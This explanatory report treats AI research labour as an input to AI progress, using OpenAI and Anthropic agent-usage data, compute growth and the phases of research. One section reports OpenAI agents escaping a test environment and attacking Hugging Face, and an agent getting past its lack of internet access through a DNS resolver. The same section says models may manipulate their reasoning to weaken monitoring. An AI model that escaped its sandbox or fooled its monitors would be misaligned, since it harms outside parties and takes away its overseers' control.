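# AI research labour as an input to AI progress: how fast it can grow and whether it has broken earlier trends

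## Why AI research labour could grow faster than money, chips and staff

AI research labour is AI research and engineering work that AI systems do instead of people, such as writing the code for an experiment, launching it, finding out why it crashed and proposing the next one. These systems are mostly agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. An agent is built around a trained model. Running that model is called inference, and it uses much the same chips as training, the process that produces the model.

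Until very recently, AI research labour was too scarce to matter much. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, reported that the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below the working time of its people before June 2026, and 3.1 times as long by mid-August. Running time doesn't measure how much the agents got done. People normally explain AI progress by older inputs: researchers, computing power ("compute") and the money that pays for both. All three have grown fast, but they take time to expand.

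### The older inputs and what holds them back

Growth figures in this field come either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. An input that multiplies by *g* each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months, so one that triples each year doubles every 7.6 months. Modest-looking differences between yearly factors compound quickly. After four years, an input that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year reaches 39 times its starting size, while one that grows by a factor of 5 reaches 625 times.

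*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates showing that staff numbers at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2025. These estimates count all employees, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. Either way, the trend seems unlikely to last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, or about 7 per cent a year. A few companies can grow faster than that pool by hiring from it, but only while they are small relative to it. A laboratory of 5,000 people that kept growing 2.5-fold a year would need nearly half a million people after five years.

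Training compute goes into producing a model that a company releases or deploys. Experiment compute goes into trial runs and tests that never become a product. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as agents that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. There seems to be no good data on how fast experiment compute has grown, so they use the growth of the chip supply instead.

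The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *AI chip production*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in total capacity must eventually fall to the same rate. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

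Training compute for the leading language models has grown faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer, and buying better chips. The cost of training rose by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and since 2023 each dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplied, these give roughly the fivefold growth. But neither a training run's share of the world's chips nor its length can keep increasing forever.

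Factories, electricity and construction time limit how fast the supply of chips can grow. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Money is also a limit. After first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. A June 2026 projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the capital spending of those four firms and Oracle exceeding their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to draw on reserves or outside funding, and the pace of growth would depend on what investors and lenders will tolerate.

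| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading laboratories, 2022–2025 | 2–3× | 8–12 months | Hiring and training people |
| Total AI chip capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Chip factories, data centres, power |
| Capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | The same |
| Training compute of leading models, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | Chip supply, cost, length of runs |
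| Capital spending of four technology firms, 2025 to 2026 (planned) | 1.8× | 15 months | Cash flow, borrowing |

### Smooth inputs, smooth progress

None of these inputs jumps, and according to a well-known argument, AI capability should therefore not jump either. The argument grew out of a dispute about "takeoff", the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the technology itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional) is coming, something nearly as good should arrive first and have effects nearly as large.

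*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a mechanism. In the model, capability rises continuously with training compute and with research that improves the algorithms. Useful AI attracts spending, which buys bigger training runs and more research on hardware and software. The more capable systems that result then take over some of that research. A sudden jump in capability would require a sudden jump in one of the inputs, and staff, chips and capital do not grow that way.

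Decent evidence supports the compute half of this. Cunningham and colleagues observe that capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's score for each model, which combines many benchmarks), has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. On the slope they use, ten times the compute goes with about 15 more points. An input that grows by the same factor every year therefore adds about the same number of points every year, which produces a smooth trend.

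Smooth progress can still be fast, though. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Even leaving aside most kinds of sudden jump, he gave about a 15 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 60 per cent chance that it would last less than five. So the argument allows for very fast progress, provided some input can grow very fast.

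Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff will be abrupt, went through Christiano's essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then debated it. Christiano thinks the main disagreement is about the period before superintelligent AI exists. He expects weaker systems to have changed the world radically by then. He thinks his opponents believe that something makes weaker systems far less useful. If so, the effects could come all at once even if the inputs rose smoothly. Recent experience supports Christiano's view, at least inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code there, even though GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

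### What is different about AI labour

AI research labour is the input most likely to grow steeply. A laboratory with a good enough model can start another thousand copies as soon as it has chips to run them on, and every copy begins with the same skills. Adding a thousand human engineers takes longer because the laboratory has to find and train them. Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute available to one leading developer today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands. That estimate assumes AI systems that can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, and nobody has yet shown that such systems exist.

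A company can also reassign this labour within days, because chips that answered customers' questions last week can run research agents this week without any new construction. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. When a better model is ready, the company can upgrade all its agents at once by loading the model onto the chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues emphasise that improved AI systems can go back into research almost immediately, whereas improved hardware has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

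AI research labour runs on chips, but it could grow faster than the number of chips because its supply is roughly the product of four factors: the number of chips (counted by their computing power), the share of them that runs research agents, the amount of work that a given amount of compute yields, and the quality of that work. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year, the share doubles and the work per unit of compute rises 1.8-fold, agents do nine times as much work as the year before, not counting any gain in quality.

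The 1.8 in that example is close to a measured value. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* include an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Prices are much looser evidence of the same trend. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level. A laboratory cannot benefit fully from that fall, because it usually wants its research done by the newest model rather than by last year's model at a lower price.

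Unlike the other factors, the share of chips used for AI labour has a ceiling. A company that raises this share from 0.5 per cent of its compute to 50 per cent multiplies its AI labour a hundred times, but cannot repeat that increase. In the example above, growth drops from 9 times a year to 4.5 once the share stops rising. That would still be much faster than growth in the chip supply, but most of the apparently explosive growth in the early months could come from moving existing chips to AI labour.

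Reallocating chips also means giving up the experiments they could have run or the revenue they could have earned. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an analysis from May 2026 in which demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Another piece on the list says that the leading laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. They could therefore expand by taking a larger share, but they would have to bid against everybody else.

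### Three places where a trend could break

A break from trend is a lasting change in a growth rate, so fast growth alone does not qualify. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and further growth at that rate would continue the trend. With AI research labour, a break could appear in the quantity of labour, in total research effort, or in the rate of AI progress. People often confuse these, but a break in the quantity of labour need not produce a break in either of the others.

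Research effort is the combined input of human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute. To see how much one component moves the total, economists use elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1 per cent change in one input while the others stay fixed. If doubling the agents adds almost nothing to the research that gets done, the elasticity is near zero. Cunningham and colleagues cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from budgets. A laboratory that got more research from an extra dollar of agents than from an extra dollar of salaries would shift money to agents until the advantage disappeared. At that point each input's elasticity equals its share of spending, and the growth of research effort is a weighted average:

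$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K$$

Here $g$ is a growth rate (the logarithm of the yearly factor), $S$ is a share of spending, and the subscripts stand for human labour, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs the agents.

Suppose staff and experiment compute both triple each year while agent compute grows tenfold. If agents take 5 per cent of spending, total research effort grows about 3.2 times a year instead of 3, a difference outsiders would not notice. If they take 40 per cent, it grows about 4.9 times a year. The spending share therefore matters as much as the growth rate, and no laboratory has published it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the share is still low and leave the growth of research effort at threefold a year for now. The budget argument also depends on laboratories having had time to find the right mix of inputs. That is doubtful because agent use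 changes from month to month, and the shares may show only what managers currently believe about the best mix.

"Uplift" is the factor by which AI raises the output or speed of the people who use it. An uplift figure means little unless it is clear which output or which task's speed was measured. An engineer who writes twice as much code with an agent has an uplift of 2 in code. If she still spends the rest of her week waiting for experiments to finish, her uplift in completed research projects could be close to 1.

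Even a real break from trend in research effort might not produce one in AI progress. Chan and colleagues give several reasons: ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need compute and training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Whitfill and Cunningham, who work at the evaluation organisation METR and co-wrote the economists' paper, consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the least certain link in the chain. Whether that effect could ever be strong enough for progress to keep speeding up with staff and compute held fixed depends on much the same unknowns.

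Slower growth in training compute can also hide the effect. In the simplest version of the model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a given level of capability requires. One standard estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so with training compute growing fivefold, the product grows fifteenfold. Suppose AI labour raised the annual growth of algorithmic efficiency from threefold to fivefold, a very large break, while shortages of power or capital cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to threefold. The product would still grow fifteenfold, and anyone watching only the capabilities of new models would see nothing unusual.

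## How much AI labour a laboratory can deploy

The supply of AI research labour is easiest to work out in tokens, because a laboratory can count the tokens its agents use and knows roughly how much compute they take. Over any period, the useful work that agents do is

$$L = C \times s \times \tau \times w$$

Here $C$ is the laboratory's research compute, $s$ is the share of it that runs agents, $\tau$ is the number of tokens per unit of compute, and $w$ is the useful work per token. Doubling any one doubles the supply of AI labour, but they change at very different rates.

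Research compute is the slow one. If it grows in line with the world's chip stock, it rises about 1.8-fold in six months.

### Getting more work out of the same chips

The number of tokens produced per unit of compute depends on the size of the model and on how well the software keeps the chips busy. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes software improvements for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026. Engineers used Sol, the largest of these models, to study the traffic on OpenAI's servers and spread requests more evenly, so that fewer chips sat idle. Sol also rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. These rewrites and other kernel work cut the cost of serving the models by 20 per cent, so the same money now pays for 1.25 times as many tokens.

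Another gain came from speculative decoding. A large model normally produces one token per pass through its network, and each pass must finish before the next can start. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so each correct prediction saves a pass. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model and supervised the training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI says the work improved token-generation efficiency by more than 15 per cent.

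If these two gains were independent and applied to all of the work, they would multiply to about 1.4. The true figure is probably lower, because speculative decoding speeds up writing new tokens but not reading old ones.

Agents read far more than they write. After each action, the agent's software gives the model the whole history of the task again, plus the latest result. If a task takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model would process 930,000 tokens of input without reusing earlier work, although only 60,000 of them are new. Prompt caching stores the results of processing earlier text, so the model only has to process the new part. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists Sol's input at $5 per million tokens, with a 25 per cent surcharge for writing to the cache and a 90 per cent discount for reading from it. At those prices, caching cuts the input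 bill for this task from $4.65 to about $0.81. Caching only works if the earlier text stays exactly the same, so OpenAI's software adds new material at the end and never edits what came before.

A model does more useful work per token when it completes a task more directly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, and its agent software keeps unnecessary text out of the model's history, for instance by capping each tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model asks for more. Lovable, a customer that builds software with these models, found that GPT-5.6 needed about 25 per cent fewer steps and 35 to 48 per cent fewer tool calls than the previous model. Smaller models can also take over simple jobs. OpenAI quotes another customer, Hypha, whose agents kept 98 per cent of GPT-5.5's accuracy at extracting information from documents when they switched to the smaller Luna, at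 an eighteenth of the cost. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own figures and customer testimonials, and neither customer was doing AI research.

A laboratory may also accept less work per token to get results sooner. GPT-5.6 has a setting called "ultra", in which four agents work on a task in parallel. It raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent, but OpenAI acknowledges that it uses more tokens. That could be worthwhile when a researcher is waiting for the answer, but it means token counts can grow much faster than useful work.

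### Why the share can jump, and why it has to stop

In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had risen a hundredfold over the previous six months. The share was therefore at most 1 per cent at the start, and probably far lower, because OpenAI was still using research compute for training and experiments at the end of that period.

No other factor in the formula grows that fast. Even under the generous assumptions that, in the same six months, research compute grew 1.8-fold, serving improvements delivered the full factor of 1.4, and useful work per token doubled, the combined increase would be 5-fold. The share can grow so much faster because changing it takes a decision and some software, while increasing any other factor requires construction or research. The share also started very low, presumably because earlier agents weren't good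 enough to justify giving them many chips.

A hundredfold rise in six months means a doubling every 27 days, which can't last long. OpenAI hasn't published the share itself. At that pace, a share of 1 per cent in early July would have passed 50 per cent in December, and a share of 10 per cent would have done so in September.

The ceiling also limits what reallocation can add over a longer period. If the share starts at $s_0$ and can't rise above $s_{max}$, it can multiply the supply by at most $s_{max}/s_0$ in total. Over $T$ years, its average contribution per year is therefore at most

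$$\left(\frac{s_{max}}{s_0}\right)^{1/T}$$

If a laboratory raises the share of its compute that runs AI agents from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, its AI labour grows 500-fold. This looks like an explosion if it happens within a year. Spread over five years, the same increase contributes a factor of 3.5 a year, and over ten years only 1.9. The practical ceiling could be well below 50 per cent, because agents also need chips for experiments to test their ideas. A company can delay reaching the ceiling by moving chips from customers to research, but it can do that only once as well.

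### Why tokens grew only 22-fold

OpenAI reported in the same July announcement that its internal agentic token usage (the tokens that agents use inside the company) had grown only about 22-fold over the six months. In the formula, the number of tokens is $C \times s \times \tau$. If research compute grew 1.8-fold and the share 100-fold, tokens should have grown 180-fold, unless each unit of compute yielded only an eighth as many tokens as before. That would be strange when OpenAI was making its servers more efficient.

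The two figures most likely cover different things. OpenAI mentions sales, marketing and finance alongside research when it discusses them, so the token count seems to include the whole company, and other departments increased their use more slowly than research. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, output tokens for the median active user in research were 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department.

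Even 56-fold is far short of 180, though a median can miss a lot of growth among the heaviest users. Compute per token may also have risen, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each token and long histories take more work to process. OpenAI may also have moved some agents from servers it counted as product compute to servers it counts as research compute, which would have raised the share without any extra work.

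The 100-fold figure is best read as evidence of how quickly a company can reassign its chips. The 22-fold figure comes closer to measuring the amount of AI labour, but it probably includes a lot of work unrelated to research.

### What the September report measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers only the research organisation and reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts this into 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours that a person works. That is about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The count includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start, so a single request from a researcher can produce many hours of running time.

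This figure measures how long OpenAI's agents run, not how much research they produce. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026, in Fortune) misreports it as "more than three days of research output" for each day that the human researchers work. An agent that works for six hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that works for six hours and succeeds. A faster model that finished the same jobs in half the time would lower the figure.

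OpenAI also reported that by mid-August the median person in its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day through agents, and the person at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median person used agents only modestly.

These are API prices, which OpenAI charges outside developers. They probably overstate what the company pays to run its own agents, because they include any profit margin. But if chips are so scarce that OpenAI could otherwise have sold the same tokens to customers, the list price is a fair estimate of what it gives up. The dollar figure can also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they use no more tokens. At Sol's July price of $30 per million output tokens, $600 would buy 20 million tokens, or many more if most were input read from a cache.

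"Researcher" here means everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. The usage data leave out some of the tools these people use.

Agents also seem to have increased how much people get done. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over that period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

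OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. The growth in monitoring is another reason to be careful about using running time to measure labour, since an agent that watches a training run overnight could log many hours while doing very little.

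As agents have given more technical help, people at OpenAI have sought less of it from colleagues. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel that people run. This is good evidence that agents replaced some human labour, though only in one kind of work.

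OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier that identified what researchers had asked agents to do, estimated how long a person would have needed, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Agents still needed a lot of supervision on longer tasks. Over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The analysis excludes sessions with unclear outcomes, and agents may do better or worse on those.

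In July, before OpenAI published its report, METR (2026) pointed out that companies' reports on AI's contribution to their research tend to favour successes and make it hard to compare that contribution with human effort. OpenAI's report is less selective than a list of anecdotes, because it covers most agent use and includes failures. But OpenAI chose the measures, and no outsider has checked them.

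### Usage since September

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's sequel of 18 November, reports that the median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 in October and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. The median had quadrupled in about two months since mid-August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures as $1,500 and $11,000. At list prices, $2,400 a day over 250 working days comes to $600,000 a year per researcher.

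Running time also rose. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. The August figure of 3.1 was per day of human work. If people work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, so running time grew roughly 2.6-fold between mid-August and October. The same conversion gives about 0.7 for May, which is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that, before June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

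About two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at their busiest moments. The average number running across day and night was about two, so they seem to start agents in bursts and leave them idle much of the time.

| What OpenAI measured | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute used for internal coding inference | Six months to July 2026 | 100× | 4 weeks |
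| Internal agentic tokens | Six months to July 2026 | 22× | 6 weeks |
| Output tokens of the median user in research | November 2025 to June 2026 | 56× | 5 weeks |
| Agent running time per researcher | May to October 2026 | 11× | 6 weeks |
| Median daily use at API prices | Mid-August to October 2026 | 4× | About 4 weeks |

All of these measures doubled every four to six weeks, while the chip stock takes about seven months to double. Efficiency gains are too small to explain the difference, so most of the growth must have come from giving agents a larger share of the chips. The limit on reallocation therefore applies to every row of the table, and growth at this pace should end within months. The figures through October don't yet show a clear slowdown.

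The agents also became more reliable, according to OpenAI. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks people delegated.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the useful work it does. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take the researcher three hours, then spends half an hour checking the result, whether or not the agent succeeded. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the agent saves 0.69 hours on average, which leaves 0.19 hours after the checking. At 46 per cent, it saves 1.38 hours and leaves 0.88, more than four times as much. The half hour for checking is made up, but the effect is general, so running time could understate how fast AI labour has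 grown as well as overstate it.

### Supply that a company can switch off

How much AI labour a company can deploy depends on whether it considers its agents safe enough to run, as well as on its chips and models. Twice since July 2026, OpenAI has had to decide that its agents were too dangerous to run.

The first case came after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service where models run code during training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement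 learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

The researchers' own coding agents seem to have avoided the worst of this. Their running time reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August, a few weeks after the shutdown.

Another restriction came on 7 August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities. From then on, Astra could run only in environments with stronger security. In a set of reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI tracked, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in those workloads,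 and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

The workloads were training runs, so they provide little direct evidence about agents that do research. But researchers could easily make the same substitution with agents. If a company restricts only its best model, they can switch to the next best and keep as many agents running as before. In the formula, useful work per token falls while the share stays about the same.

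OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models until it had hardened its systems further. OpenAI's own wording was a little narrower and covered inference with tools, which agents need to do research.

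Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company now bars internet access during frontier model training.

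Some of October's reported growth in agent use was probably a return to normal after the pause, which took up 11 of September's 30 days. If researchers had used no agents on those days and the usual amount on the other 19, September's average would have been 63 per cent of its normal level, and a return to normal in October would have looked like growth of 58 per cent. OpenAI reported growth of 62 per cent for the median researcher. The real rebound was probably smaller than 58 per cent, because researchers could presumably still use less capable models during the pause. The rise of 105 per cent at the 90th percentile is also too large for a rebound alone.

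Safeguards also reduce the supply of AI labour even when nothing is on hold. Since the July attack, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the rule covers all inference with tools. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run about 17 per cent fewer agents. That would cancel most of the gain from the kernel improvements in GPT-5.6.

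Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this kind of limit to become more important. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out as it works. He thinks this is becoming less reliable because the newest models can manipulate that reasoning or complete complex tasks without writing any. In an essay that Kahn describes, Pachocki predicts that AI progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, a laboratory may soon have enough chips to run many more agents than it is confident it can monitor.

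## Which research tasks AI can do, and how well

A laboratory can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by switching to a better model. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in one formula for effective AI labour:

$$N = K \times C^{\gamma}$$

Here $K$ is the inference compute that runs research agents, and $C$ is the model's capability, defined as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, where ECI is its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much capability counts compared with the number of copies. Each extra ECI point therefore multiplies effective labour by $e^{\gamma}$.

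With an exponent of 0.2, each copy of a model that scores ten points higher is worth $e^{0.2 \times 10}$, or about 7.4, copies of the older model. A one-point gain is worth 22 per cent more copies. But if the better model costs three times as much to run, the same budget pays for only a third as many copies, and the gain falls from a factor of 7.4 to about 2.5.

Nobody knows the exponent very well. Cunningham and colleagues take a range of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson on the trade-off between training and inference. A developer can get better answers by training a model with more compute, or by letting it use more compute on each problem, for instance by making many attempts. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need 9.5 times as much inference to make up the difference if the exponent is 0.15,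 and 90 times as much if it is 0.3. The derivation mixes two studies with different tasks and generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that it is out of date.

This uncertainty grows with the gap between models' scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. Depending on the exponent, one copy of the newer model is worth from 11 to 120 copies of the older one.

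### What more copies can't do

The formula implies that enough copies of a weaker model can make up for any gap in capability, which can't be right. At an exponent of 0.2, about 3,000 copies of a model could replace one copy of a model that scores 40 points higher, whatever the task.

Making many attempts does help with some tasks. Suppose a weak model has a 10 per cent chance of fixing a certain bug, and an automatic test shows whether a fix works. Then 44 independent attempts give a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if the model has no chance of finding the fix, more attempts won't help. They also help little when nobody can tell which answer is right. And attempts are rarely independent, because every copy is the same model and tends to make the same mistakes.

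The formula can also give too much weight to quality. If today's agents already monitor training runs reliably, a laboratory that wants to monitor ten times as many runs needs roughly ten times as many agents, and using a smarter model would barely reduce that number.

METR uses an "apple-picking" model to explain why running an agent twice may not double the improvement it makes to some code, even if it can improve that code more than a person could for $1,000. In the model, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They find these quickly, and further runs then gain little. Agents should therefore beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. Their performance relative to people should also depend on how much work agents have already put into the problem, and not on how much people have. A better AI model can find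 improvements that extra copies of the old one can't.

### The phases of research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that people do at frontier AI companies. It is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own descriptions are too broad to help identify which research tasks AI can do. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

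Epoch AI sorts its own list into the six phases that OpenAI used to classify its agents' tokens, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Some phases are broader than they sound. The running phase, for example, includes watching experiments for problems, repairing large clusters of chips, and keeping customer-facing servers stable.

The researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. That has held up so far. AI is strongest at engineering and at running experiments towards a goal somebody else has set, and it is still weakest at deciding what is worth doing. It can now design and analyse whole experiments when success is easy to measure.

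There is little evidence on how well AI handles the communication part of research. Epoch AI points out that some of this work might disappear, since AI systems doing research may not need to write each other memos. Future systems might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of the tasks people do now would miss.

### Building

The most detailed evidence on building comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90 per cent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The 80 per cent figure is conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and other automatic tools wrote some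 of the code not attributed to Claude.

The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If at least 80 per cent of that came from Claude, the rest was still up to 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged per day in 2024. So a lot of Claude's code may add to what people used to write rather than replace it. In April, for example, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it.

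Anthropic says that the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Staff don't fully agree about the code's quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. In a March survey, Anthropic's researchers gave a lower median estimate of 4 times for the gain in their total output.

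Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity about what the factor of 8 might imply for research, notes that faster coding could raise the output of code only so far if the rest of an engineer's job were a strict bottleneck. If engineers had spent half their time on other work, and that work had to keep pace with the code, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. A factor of 8 therefore means that the other work has also sped up, that it takes less effort per line of code than before, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

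Part of that other work is code review. An engineer who merges 8 times as much code gives colleagues 8 times as much to read. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before merging. In a retrospective test, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude, without taking any of the reviewers' time.

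Claude has also become better at tasks with no clear specification. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days.

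A Claude model judged these successes, counting a session only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. OpenAI used a looser standard, counting tasks as successful even when people had intervened, as they did in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The two companies' tasks differ too, so their success rates aren't comparable. Cunningham and colleagues also note that developers' own test reports for recent models show low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

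### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

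Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up for real training runs, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models with each other is more informative, as is comparing them with people, at least on jobs of a few hours. The apple-picking model also predicts that agents will win on budgets this small.

METR tested the opposite case, code that people had already improved for nearly two years. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the least time on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to 86 seconds, and METR's agents started from the 86-second version.

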